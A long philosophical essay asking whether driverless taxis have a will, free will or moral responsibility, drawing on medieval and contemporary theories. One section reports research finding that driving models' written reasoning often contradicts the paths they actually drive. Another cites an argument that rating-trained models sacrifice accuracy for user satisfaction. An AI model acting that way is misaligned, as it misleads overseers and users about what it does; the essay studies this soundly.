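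Waymo's validation layer, which checks the planner's proposed path before the car follows it, may be the closest match to Aquinas's account of the will. In *De veritate*, Aquinas says that a judgement is in our power to the extent that we can judge it in turn. The validation layer assesses the planner's proposals, but it applies limits and traffic laws that people chose for it, and its learned parts depend on training that people designed. Aquinas adds that if something outside a person determines her judgement, neither her appetite nor her action is fully in her power.

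### Whether breaking a tie is agency

If the will only breaks the ties that reason leaves open, perhaps breaking them is enough for agency. Swanepoel and Corks (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* that one way of breaking a tie is a hallmark of agency, and that AI systems can't break ties that way.

This idea of will comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone with equally good reasons to become a trapeze artist or a philosopher. She could toss a coin, go over the reasons again, or commit herself to some consideration, such as her secret love of sequins, and so make it her reason for joining the circus. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason, because its force comes from an act of will. A coin toss is fine for choosing between chicken and fish on a flight, but Chang thinks it would be a mistake to choose a career that way.

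Swanepoel and Corks then sort AI systems' tie-breaking methods into four groups: logic, mathematics, arbitrary rules and randomness. Their main case is software in which several neural networks vote on what an image contains. An odd number of networks prevents a tie when there are two possible labels, but not when there are three or more. In an invented example, nine networks classify a shape on the mural, and four vote for "pedestrian", four for "painted figure" and one for "cyclist".

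| Method | How it might break the tie | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Pedestrians were more common than painted figures in the training data | Pedestrian |
| Mathematics | The networks that voted for "painted figure" were more confident on average | Painted figure |
| Arbitrary rule | The label with the lower index number wins, and "pedestrian" is lower | Pedestrian, every time |
| Randomness | Each tied network gets a random number, and the highest wins | Could be either |

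Swanepoel and Corks conclude that none of these methods creates a voluntarist reason, so AI systems lack this hallmark of agency. They present it as one hallmark among several.

The conclusion is plausible, but image recognition is a poor example for it. A network split between "dog" and "cat" has two tied beliefs. A person in the same position shouldn't will a reason either, since wanting the animal to be a dog won't make it one. Swanepoel and Corks's hiring example is fairer. A manager with two equally good candidates makes one candidate's membership of a debate club her reason for hiring that person, whereas software would fall back on one of its four methods. But a developer could write a program that picks a feature of the tied candidates at random, gives it extra weight and keeps that weight for later decisions. Swanepoel and Corks would need to explain why this isn't willing a reason.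 They would probably answer that the manager cares about debating and has a sense of who she is, while the program does not. In that case, the important difference is that the manager cares about something, and the tie only gives her an occasion to show it.

Aquinas also considers ties, in response to the objection that a hungry man standing between two equally appetising portions of food at the same distance would move towards neither. He replies that nothing prevents the man from finding some respect in which one portion is better. This way of breaking the tie is closer to reconsidering the reasons than to choosing at random.

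Blame for a collision is unlikely to rest on how the planner breaks ties between equally scored options. Driving into a pedestrian and stopping for her should never score the same, so if they did, the serious mistake was in the scoring, before any tie-breaking. We would likewise blame a human driver who tossed a coin to decide whether to stop for someone, however the coin landed, for treating that decision as one that could be left to chance.

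### Random choices and luck

Random sampling comes closer to leaving several actions open. Given exactly the same sensor readings at the mural, a planner that samples randomly might brake 999 times out of 1,000 and drive on once. If 3,000 taxis with this planner each reach the mural once a day, about three a day will drive on.

Until the random draw, the three taxis that drove on had the same software, the same penalty for hitting someone and the same estimate of the danger as the other 2,997. Nothing about them explains why they drove on, so blaming only them would mean blaming them for bad luck. Philosophers raise the same objection against libertarians, who think that free will exists and requires choices that earlier causes do not determine. If nothing about a person up to the moment of choice explains why she chose one way rather than another, it is hard to see how the choice was up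 to her.

The medieval theories contain a reply to this. On Hoffmann and Michon's reading of Aquinas, an animal might act otherwise by chance without having the *power* to act otherwise. Humans have this power and exercise it for reasons. The army doctor who stays and the one who leaves each act for a reason, though no reason compels either choice. Scotus's "superabundant sufficiency" also describes a power, not just the absence of a cause. Libertarians and their critics still argue over whether this kind of reply works for people, and Hoffmann and Michon concede that we cannot fully explain why someone settles on one set of reasons.

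Even if the reply works for people, it doesn't work for the taxi. A random draw gives the taxi no control over which path it takes. If randomness were enough for a will, engineers could make a taxi more responsible by making it more erratic. An engineer with the sensor readings and the starting numbers behind the draws could also usually work out in advance which three taxis would drive on.

### Surprise as a mark of will

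Danks and Kirby hold the taxi responsible because it selected an "unexpected option", wording that puts less weight on randomness than on surprise. There is an old idea that a machine would show a mind of its own by going beyond what its makers put into it. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

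Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He also warned against assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

Turing's reply that machines often surprised him is a good answer to Lovelace if she meant that machines can never show us anything new. But it gives little support to the idea that surprise reveals a will, because he traced the surprises to his own hurried calculations. Likewise, a developer who is surprised by what the taxi does at the mural may not have worked out what the penalties and the training data implied. Turing expected critics to credit the surprise to him rather than the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental effort whether the source is a person, a book or a machine. If so, we can learn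 little about a source from being surprised by it, since even a book, which has no will, can surprise us.

Holtgrave (2025), in *An Agent or a Tool?*, takes a similar view of AI in the arts. He argues that people attribute agency to an AI system because they lack practical knowledge. Applied to the taxi, this would mean that people say "the taxi decided to drive on" when nobody knew how to make it stop.

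Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test*, propose a stricter standard. They object to Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, because it encourages programmers to build tricks. In the Lovelace test, a machine has to produce something that its maker cannot explain, even with full knowledge of how the machine works. The result must also come from a process that the machine can repeat, so a hardware fault doesn't count. Programs often produce results that nobody anticipated, as Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* notes, but such a result passes the test only if the programmer cannot explain it afterwards. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) likewise separates surprising results from creative ones.

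The vehicles in the Uber, Cruise and Atlanta school-bus cases would probably fail this test, because investigators or the companies explained what went wrong.

A learned network is harder to judge. Engineers may be able to replay every step of its calculation but not say in ordinary language why one mural got a low risk estimate. Hardly any software could pass the Lovelace test if a replay counts as an explanation, but a great deal might pass if it doesn't, including programs that read handwritten postcodes. In that case, better tools for explaining networks would turn passes into fails without changing the networks. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci were also looking for a test of minds, and a machine could do something its maker can't explain and still not deserve blame for it.

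Surprise is also the point on which Danks and Kirby differ most from the theologians, who believed that God, our designer, foresees everything. Aquinas held that God's foreknowledge does not make our choices necessary. Fedriga explains that Ockham also thought God's knowledge of what I will do tomorrow leaves me free to do it or not. If people were responsible only for what their designer did not expect, the theologians would have to conclude that nobody has ever been responsible for anything.

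### Two identical taxis

Suppose two companies run taxis with the same software. Engineers at the first company simulate a crosswalk painted with a mural, learn that the taxi will not stop at it, and release the taxi anyway. Nobody at the second company thinks about murals. A taxi from each company then comes to a mural crosswalk with a pedestrian in the same position, and their sensors record identical readings. Neither taxi stops, and each injures a pedestrian.

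The two taxis ran the same code on the same readings and did the same thing. They differ only in what their developers had learned. If responsibility depends on whether the developers expected the action, the second taxi is responsible and the first is not. Suppose also that the first company had emailed its test results to the second that morning, and nobody had opened the message. On this view, the second taxi is to blame for the injury, but would not have been if its developers had read the email.

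We don't judge people's responsibility by whether someone else foresaw what they would do. If one mother knows that her teenage son will take the car without asking, and another mother has no idea that hers will, the two sons are equally to blame. The first mother may be more to blame than the second, since she could have hidden the keys. Similarly, a company that releases software it knows to be dangerous is much more blameworthy than one that doesn't know of the danger. What a developer foresaw matters a great deal to the developer's own responsibility, but that is a poor reason to let it determine whether the taxi is responsible.

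Danks and Kirby could reply that the developer's foresight is only evidence of who made the decision. A developer who writes a rule for crosswalks has made the decision and expects the result. If the result surprises the developer, that suggests something else made the decision, and the taxi is the obvious candidate. But foresight can mislead. The first company knew what would happen at the mural because it had run a simulation, not because it had decided how taxis should treat murals. On this reply, both taxis are responsible. The reply also fits Danks and Kirby's remark about situations that the taxi "was not explicitly programmed for", which concerns what the developer wrote, not what the developer expected.

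This is a good reply to the case of the two taxis, but it needs an account of what it takes for a decision to happen in the taxi. It isn't enough that the calculation happens there. A pocket calculator can multiply two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Nobody foresaw the answer, yet nobody thinks the calculator decided it. Whoever programmed the general rule for multiplication settled every such case without thinking about any of them.

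Danks and Kirby could point out that the taxi's rule is different, because it depends on estimates that the network learned from data and that no person wrote. This difference may show that the developers never decided what the taxi should do at a mural, but it doesn't show that the taxi decided. Perhaps nobody did, just as nobody decides where a river will flood. To have decided, the taxi would at least have to act on its own goals and its own picture of the road, which is roughly where the philosopher Christian List's account of free will begins.

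## Will as acting on one's own beliefs and goals

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an AI system has free will if it meets the same three conditions that people and animals have to meet:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

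List takes these conditions from ordinary and legal practice. A judge holds someone responsible for a planned crime but not for harm done while sleepwalking. The judge does not ask whether the defendant could break the laws of nature or controlled everything that shaped their character. For List, free will is the ordinary competence that a sleepwalker temporarily lacks.

To find out whether a machine has this competence, List adapts an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to explain and predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. This seems to make agency depend on the observer, so List treats a successful explanation only as evidence of agency. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone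 can drive, but it doesn't give them the ability.

### Beliefs and goals in the software

List defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. The taxi's software keeps a model of the objects around it, which could plausibly count as a belief. Its destination and the cost function that ranks possible paths could plausibly count as desires.

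Most of the dispute about machine beliefs concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Rewording a question can change their answer, so critics doubt that the answers reflect stable beliefs. List replies that a system trained only to predict words might still form internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate representation of the world helps with prediction. Whether a given system has such states is then an empirical question. The taxi is an easier case, since its engineers built it to represent its surroundings and to plan from that representation.

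Explanations in terms of beliefs and goals also fit the known failures quite well. In the 2018 Uber crash, the software at first took Elaine Herzberg for a vehicle and so expected her to travel along the road. On the same kind of explanation, the Waymo taxi in Atlanta moved because it believed it was obstructing a priority vehicle and had the goal of not doing so. List defends such explanations against the objection that they are only a convenient way of talking about a mechanism. He argues that a system can have a correct description at more than one level. When someone votes, her neurons fire, and it is still true that she votes for a party because she likes its policies. On this view, any beliefs would belong to the whole working system, not to the computer in the boot.

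### Open options in a deterministic machine

List argues that explaining what something does by its beliefs and goals already assumes that it has options. When we explain someone's vote this way, we assume that she could have chosen among several parties, that she compared them based on what she wanted, and that she chose accordingly. We often ask about machines in the same way. One of List's examples is asking why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction *rather than* stop.

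The taxi's code and sensor readings normally allow only one action, but List's conditions for free will require alternatives. Some compatibilists would reply that free will does not require alternatives. List instead argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system.

Suppose a taxi's software could be in only five exact states. A fixed rule determines a single next state for each of the first three.

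| Exact state now | Exact state next | Coarse description now | Coarse description next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Approaching a crosswalk | Braking |
| 2 | 5 | Approaching a crosswalk | Driving on |
| 3 | 4 | Approaching a crosswalk | Braking |

If we know that the software is in state 2, the taxi can only drive on, but if we know only that the taxi is approaching a crosswalk, it could brake or drive on. This coarser description is true and allows both actions, even though the software's rule is deterministic. List holds that the possibilities that matter for free will are the ones at this coarser level, where we describe agents and their choices.

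This is a better defence of open options than Danks and Kirby's appeal to the designer's perspective, because it doesn't depend on what any particular designer knows. But such openness is very common. A description of a tossed coin that leaves out its exact speed and spin also allows both heads and tails, although the coin does not choose. List would say that an open future amounts to a choice only when the best explanation of the system treats it as an agent.

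It is also unclear how much the coarse description should leave out. A description at the level of agency should presumably include the taxi's beliefs and goals, which in the earlier mural example were the low risk estimate and the two penalties. Once we include them, the taxi again has only one option, to drive on, even though the description leaves out the code.

People's beliefs and goals do not seem to settle their actions so strictly. List dislikes alcohol and always orders something else, but he thinks he could order a beer. He might say the taxi could have braked in the same sense, since braking was among the options it compared. That would make alternative possibilities very easy to have, because any program that picks the best of several options would have them.

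### What made the difference

For causal control, List uses the notion of a difference-making cause. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if two statements about what would happen in other circumstances are true:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other, similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

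List's example is a person raising an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. The person would not raise the arm without intending to vote "yes", and would still raise it with the same intention if the meeting were slightly different.

The taxi's low risk estimate does well on this test as an explanation of why it drove on at the mural. If the estimate had not been so low, the taxi would have braked, and if the estimate were equally low at a similar crosswalk, the taxi would drive on there too. The exact values of all the numbers in its network at that moment do worse, because a slightly different camera image would have changed some of them and the taxi would still have driven on. Saying that the taxi took the risk to be tiny therefore explains its action better than listing every value in the network.

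But the developers' choices also pass the test. If they had set a much higher collision penalty, the taxi would have braked. Showing that the taxi's own states controlled the action does not rule out that the developers' decisions also did, so the test supports at most dividing responsibility between the taxi and its developers.

A system can also represent something without that representation controlling the relevant action. An earlier design decision by Uber kept its vehicle from braking hard in the last second before the collision, whatever it "believed" about the crash.

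### Whether written reasons steer the car

Some experimental driving models write a short explanation before they produce a path. If a model writes that a person is waiting beside the mural and that it will slow down, that sentence may seem to state the belief and intention behind its braking, though it might not.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, checked whether such sentences match what the models do. They tested ten models, some built for driving and others for general use, on scenes from KITScenes LongTail, a collection of a thousand driving situations that they recorded over two years. They chose road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at high speed because there is little to explain in ordinary traffic. A small classifier identified the steering and acceleration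 that each model's text described, and the researchers compared these with the path the model produced.

Depending on the model, the text and the path disagreed on at least one of four actions in 50% to 97% of the scenes. On average, between 50% and 77% of the individual actions matched.

The text could still have some influence despite the disagreement, so the researchers also interfered with it. They removed the reasoning from four driving models and scored the resulting paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. The average scores changed by less than 0.2, and three of the four went up. In two of these models, they also made the text increasingly random until it was nonsense, and the paths remained largely sensible. By List's first statement, the written reasons therefore did not make the difference to how well these models drove, though individual paths may have changed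 more than the averages show.

Eight of the ten models scored higher when a simple program carried out the actions described in their text than with their own driving. A taxi running one of those eight could write that it should slow down for the pedestrian and then drive on without slowing. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two that drove best in the test, which usually did better when their driving did not follow their text.

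NVIDIA, the chipmaker that developed the Alpamayo models, had tried to train an earlier one to match its words to its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a program that translated each path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left. The program gave the model a reward of 1 if the text agreed with the path on both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise.

| Training | Quality of written reasoning (0–5) | Agreement between text and path (0–1) |
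|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Reward for good reasoning only | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Rewards for good reasoning and for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |

Rewarding only good reasoning made *Alpamayo-R1* write better explanations but follow them less often. An extra reward for agreement between the explanation and the path corrected this, but the explanation still may not influence the path. The part of the model that produces the path receives camera information as well as the text, so the same images could separately lead to the explanation and a matching path.

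Wagner and colleagues also note that a model may reason internally before it writes anything. Their results are therefore evidence against treating the written sentences as the taxi's beliefs and intentions, but not evidence that the taxi has none. They scored planned paths without simulating how other traffic would react, so the scores only approximate real driving.

### The chess computer and the thermostat

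A chess computer evaluates the legal moves and plays the one that its objective function rates highest, so if a planner that scores its options has free will, the chess computer seems to have it too. List finds this conclusion counterintuitive. He excludes the chess computer because we can describe it just as well without mentioning choice, as a system in which a fixed rule leads from each position to the next. It is likewise simpler to describe a thermostat as a switch than as something that "believes" a room is too cold and "wants" it warmer.

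List attributes free will to a system only when treating it as a chooser is clearly better than the alternatives, as it often is with people. He adds that this could also be true of an AI system so complex that other explanations are impractical.

The simplified planner at the mural belongs with the chess computer, because comparing two numbers explains everything it does. A real taxi is harder to classify. Nobody could explain a turn across traffic by citing the numbers in a neural network, so List's rule might seem to favour treating the taxi as something that makes choices.

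But Dennett also described a *design stance*, from which we explain a thing by what its parts are for and how they work, as we would with an alarm clock. The explanations of the robotaxi failures, such as Uber's resetting of its tracking and Cruise's misclassified impact, are mostly of this kind. They also suggested what to repair, and talk of the car's beliefs seems to add little to them. Where engineers can trace a failure this way, the taxi looks closer to the chess computer than to a person.

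End-to-end networks have fewer separate parts to blame, so the case for treating them as choosers is stronger. Oddly, this means a company could strengthen the case that its taxi has free will by making the software harder to understand. List would expect the opposite. He thinks people find explanations in terms of beliefs and goals easy to follow, so the demand for explainable AI gives designers a reason to build systems with stable beliefs and goals.

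Some definitions of agency would include the chess computer. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. A chess computer that looks several moves ahead has this ability, and so does a planner that predicts what would happen on each path. A network that turns camera images directly into steering may not have it.

### Why free will is not enough for blame

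In List's account, whether an action is free does not depend on whether anyone predicted it. List's friends can predict what he will drink, and he still chooses it. By the same reasoning, the developers' correct prediction that the taxi would brake at white stripes is not evidence that it lacked free will.

List also does not think that free will requires consciousness. Consciousness concerns what experiences are like for whoever has them, while an outside observer can check the three conditions for free will. Many philosophers think we can coherently imagine a "zombie" that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, and on List's definition it would have free will. We can also imagine a being that has experiences but never chooses anything. Some philosophers would object that nothing can have real beliefs or goals without being conscious. List leaves that possibility open but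 prefers definitions that do not assume it.

He also denies that free will is enough for moral responsibility. Great apes plausibly meet the three conditions for free will, but he thinks non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. If he is right, the last step of Danks and Kirby's argument fails even if the earlier steps succeed. A taxi with free will could choose a harmful action without being to blame for it, as a chimpanzee might when it injures a keeper.

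In 2025 the philosopher Frank Martela used List's three conditions to argue that AI agents built on large language models already have "functional free will". List sees his paper as offering a framework and does not claim that any current system has free will. He also objects to the word "functional" because it may suggest a lesser kind of free will than a "physical" kind. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. Even if Martela is right, taxis may still lack free will, since a taxi's planner need not be built on a language model.

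### Lessons that nobody meant to teach

None of this helps Danks and Kirby with their second case, in which the taxi has learned something its developer did not intend. Their best support here comes from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), in which the philosopher Fred Dretske examines when the content of an internal state helps explain what a system does.

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools, and the bend switches on the heating. The strip carries information about the temperature, but it controls the heating because an engineer wanted to use that information. A bird that eats a foul-tasting butterfly and falls ill avoids butterflies with the same markings from then on. Some state of its brain occurs when it sees those markings. That state came to control what the bird does *because* it indicated the markings, and this happened through learning rather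 than anyone's design. Dretske concluded that the state now has the function of indicating the markings, so it can also misrepresent them, and that what it represents is part of the reason the bird turns away.

The same may be true of the taxi. Suppose its network has learned to estimate risk from a crosswalk's white stripes instead of from the person beside them. An internal state occurs when stripes are in view, and training linked that state to high risk estimates because stripes and danger occurred together in the examples. No developer chose this link. When the stripes cause the taxi to brake at an empty crosswalk, the reason for braking is the taxi's, not the developer's. It makes little difference that the developers chose the training examples and rewards. An experimenter chooses where to put a laboratory rat's food, and the rat still presses the lever for its own reasons.

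The argument works less well for the action at the mural. The lesson about stripes explains why the taxi brakes at stripes, but at the mural the state that would have led it to brake did not occur. The taxi then drove on because of the penalty for needless braking, which the developers had set deliberately. It therefore did not act on the reason of its own that was supposed to make it responsible.

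It may also matter whether the taxi itself did the learning. Dretske thought that instincts do not give an animal reasons of its own in this sense, because natural selection among its ancestors put them in place. Waymo trains a network and then copies it to every taxi, so what the network learned about stripes looks more like an instinct than like the bird's discovery. One could reply that a perfect copy of a learner's network preserves what the learner learned. The objection would not apply to a taxi that learned on its own trips.

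Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rules by which it responds. A thermostat does not meet this condition, even if it adjusts its threshold. A taxi that remembers where a cyclist was a second ago but applies the same fixed rules all day would seem not to meet it either. However, they count some artificial networks with internal feedback as changing in the required way, so whether a particular taxi qualifies would depend on the details of its network.

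Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, thinks Dretske's criteria are too easy to meet. Systems that learn from labelled examples and systems that learn by reinforcement both meet them, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. Butlin counts only the reinforcement learners as agents. Reinforcement learning depends on the consequences of outputs, so the system learns to act in ways that Butlin describes as exploiting how its outputs affect its later inputs. A system trained on labelled examples only learns to give a better output for each input separately.

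A taxi may contain both software that is an agent on Butlin's account and software that isn't. Waymo uses reinforcement learning in its simulator, and a planner trained this way might learn to slow down early because that gives it a better view later. The network that underestimated the risk at the mural may have learned only to match labels. If so, the planner would be an agent, but it would have acted on a mistake made by a network that isn't one.

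### Trading a collision against delays

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) denies that optimising systems can be agents. Sarma argues that an agent must be able to follow norms, which are standards that apply even in situations that no list of rules covers. To do this, the agent must treat some boundaries as absolute instead of weighing them against benefits, and it must be able to stop when it is about to cross one, even if going on would score higher.

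Sarma criticizes language models trained on human ratings. This training combines everything that people value into a single score. If accuracy adds 100 points to the score, the model will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. With a larger penalty for inaccuracy, it would take more points of satisfaction to outweigh accuracy, but the model would still give accuracy up for enough of them.

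The invented planner, for example, treats one collision as being as bad as a thousand needless stops. The developers could tell it to put safety before everything else, but every path carries some risk, so it would never leave the depot unless they also told it how much risk was acceptable. Sarma argues that a threshold like this shows where a supposedly absolute value can be traded against others.

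Human drivers accept such risks too. Anyone who drives to a shop instead of walking accepts a tiny chance of hitting someone in return for convenience, and we don't conclude that drivers cannot follow norms. Sarma answers that people optimise some of the time but also have something outside the optimising process that can halt it, but concedes that no outside observation can conclusively show that a system has this mechanism. We therefore have to rely on our own experience, much as Ockham did for the freedom to go against reason.

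The argument is also harder to apply to a whole taxi because Waymo's validation layer can block a path even if the planner scored it highly. Sarma regards safety filters as outside management of an optimiser, but this layer is as much a part of the taxi as the planner is. Sarma's better objection is that a filter catches only the kinds of violation that people prepared it for. If nobody had thought to make the layer block driving around a school bus, it could not determine that doing so was wrong.

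### Acting on someone else's initiative

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that a self-driving car is an agent but denies that it acts independently. The car uses representations of its surroundings to pursue goals while following traffic rules, but people supervise it and can stop it or change its software. It lacks *responsible agency*, which includes the ability to understand criticism of one's actions and to defend or change them in response.

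Nyholm compares the car to a small child whose parent has told it to rake the leaves. The child may do most of the raking, but the parent had the idea, is watching, and will step in if the raking goes badly. Nyholm regards the raking as something they do together. If an adult takes a child along to rob a bank and the child holds the gun, we blame the adult, even though the child again does most of the work.

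Which human plays the adult's role depends on the car. Nyholm discusses two crashes from 2016. After one of its test cars hit a bus in California, Google accepted "some responsibility" and promised to improve the software. After a man died in a Tesla on Autopilot, Tesla said that the customer was always in control and responsible. Nyholm finds Tesla's model reasonable where someone in the car is supervising and can take over. Where engineers monitor the cars and update them to drive as the engineers think they should, the engineers are mainly responsible. A driverless taxi is closer to the second case. On the Austin trip, a human assistant collaborated directly with the Waymo taxi by telling it, wrongly, that there was no active school bus.

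List replies that a system can have free will while it is carrying out a task, even if someone else started it. An animal does not permanently lose its agency when it hibernates. Some machines also need very little prompting, such as an imagined drone that patrols a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody described to it in advance. A taxi that works all day, choosing its own routes and parking places, falls between this drone and a machine that waits for each instruction.

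Acting on someone else's initiative does not usually remove responsibility. If an adult robs a bank because a friend told him to, we blame both of them. We would excuse a child who did the same, but much more because the child doesn't yet understand what is wrong with robbing banks than because someone else had the idea. The collaboration Nyholm describes is a good reason to hold the engineers responsible, including for actions they could not predict, since people who knowingly use a dangerous and unpredictable device can be responsible for the harm it does. But the reason not to blame the taxi is that it cannot understand a complaint about its driving, which would still be true if it had gone out without being sent.

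## Will as having values of one's own

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in having attitudes towards their own desires. A dog that wants its dinner acts on a desire of its own, but it presumably never wishes that it were less greedy. On Frankfurt's theory and several later ones, responsibility depends on how an agent relates to its motives, so a taxi could have beliefs and goals, and act on them, without being responsible for anything.

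### Wanting to want something

Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire. A person's will, in his sense, is the first-order desire that moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Course notes from Pomona College describe his example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand patients better. The doctor doesn't want the craving to lead to drug-taking. Someone who does want a particular desire to move her to act has a second-order volition, and Frankfurt thinks that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. He calls the rest, including animals, young children and some adults, "wantons". A wanton may have conflicting desires and may reason well about how to satisfy them, but it doesn't care which of them moves it to act.

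Frankfurt then compares two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist the craving. The unwilling addict wants the craving not to move him. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. His will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and can be responsible for taking it. Frankfurt writes that the willing addict "has made his will his own" (quoted in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare). *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (Sripada, 2017) explains that the pair is unusual because both addicts lack control but differ in whether taking the drug expresses who they are. Theories based on control and theories based on self-expression therefore give different answers about them.

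The taxi seems to be a wanton. In the invented mural example, the planner compared the penalty for a collision with the penalty for needless braking, and the taxi drove on. Nothing in the software represented a preference about which penalty should determine what the taxi did, so the taxi was neither reluctant nor content to drive on.

Engineers could add a second level. For example, a monitoring program could record the share of decisions near pedestrians that the braking penalty determines, and raise the collision penalty whenever that share exceeds 5%. This has the structure of a preference about which motive should determine an action, but few people would think it made the taxi a person. The Pomona notes ask why anyone should stop at the second order rather than a third or fourth. If a craving can be alien to someone, the wish to be rid of it might be too.

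Frankfurt would probably say that the taxi doesn't identify with the monitor's 5% limit as a person identifies with her considered wishes. He could not object that an engineer set the limit, because he thinks what matters is what we are, not how we came to be that way. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes him as seeing no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent.

### Changing the scene at the crosswalk

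John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza place more weight on control and its history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they are among the compatibilists who deny that responsibility requires the freedom to do otherwise. Suppose a learner driver turns right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have forced the car right if she had tried anything else, but never touches them. The car could only have gone right, but the learner still steered it there. Fischer and Ravizza call the control she exercised "guidance control".

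An agent has guidance control if the process that produces the action responds to reasons and is the agent's own. We test whether the process responds to reasons by keeping it the same and changing the reasons. The process must be regularly receptive, meaning that through it the agent recognises reasons in a pattern we can understand. It only has to be weakly reactive, meaning that in at least one situation it would lead the agent to act differently because there was good reason to. A man who sees many good reasons to get out of bed, but would get up only for a fire, could meet both requirements.

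Engineers could test a taxi this way by keeping its software fixed and changing the scene:

| Change to the scene | What a driver has reason to do | Failure | What repeated failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small child stands beside the mural instead of an adult | Take extra care | The taxi passes at full speed | The software does not treat a person's vulnerability as a reason |
| A police officer signals "stop" at a green light | Stop despite the light | The taxi drives on | The software follows traffic lights but does not recognise who can overrule them |
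| A billboard shows a picture of a stop sign | Carry on | The taxi stops in the road | The software responds to red octagons, whether or not they are instructions |

A single failure would show little, because sun glare may have affected a camera, and human drivers sometimes miss police officers too. Engineers would need to repeat each test with different people, clothes and lighting. If the taxi stopped for officers in yellow jackets but not for those in dark ones, it would be following a learned proxy. Similarly, a taxi that consistently braked for people near white stripes but not for people near murals would not be treating people as the reason to brake.

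The taxi easily passes the test of weak reactivity, since it would have braked at the mural if its risk estimate had been higher. The test of receptivity is harder for it to pass. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person whose process fails to respond to reasons normally lacks guidance control, unless she is responsible for the condition of that process, as a drunk driver is. The taxi did not choose its training examples, so its failure at the mural would excuse it.

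A taxi that passed every test might still not meet the other requirement, that its way of deciding be its own. In Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make their way of deciding their own by coming to see themselves, usually while growing up, as the source of their actions and as fair targets for praise and resentment. Nothing in Waymo's descriptions of its software suggests that the taxi sees itself this way. Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to recognise some moral reasons, and a test of stopping distances can't measure whether a taxi does.

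### Plum, Ernie and the people who made them

The case for requiring ownership comes from thought experiments about manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* treats as a problem for both Frankfurt and Fischer. In one, from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann loves philosophy and works at it 12 hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves working long hours and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. Since their minds are now alike in every relevant way, the difference must lie in how they got their values.

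Derk Pereboom uses thought experiments about manipulation to argue against compatibilism. In each of his four cases, a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons, after deliberating in a way that meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and produce the selfish reasoning that leads him to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, so that in his present circumstances he decides to kill.
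3. Plum's family and community trained him strictly as a child, with the same result.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and he reasons and kills in the same way.

Most people would not blame Plum in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make Plum responsible. It should not matter, for instance, whether the neuroscientists acted a few seconds or forty years before the killing. If he is right, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and if determinism is true, neither is anyone else.

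Mele's zygote argument reaches a similar point in one step. Diana, who knows the complete state and laws of a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie has excellent self-control. When the time comes, he thinks it over, judges that the act is best and does it. If Diana's plan means that Ernie is not responsible, and an ordinary conception in the same universe doesn't differ from his in any way that matters, then nobody in that universe is responsible for anything.

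Compatibilists answer these arguments in two ways. Some, such as Frankfurt and Gary Watson, take a hard line and accept that the manipulated person can be responsible. Others take a soft line and look for a difference between that person and the rest of us. Fischer takes a soft line on Plum's first case and a hard line on the second case and on Ernie. He argues that neuroscientists who program someone at the start of life do not override a way of reasoning that the person already had, so the way of reasoning they produce can be the person's own.

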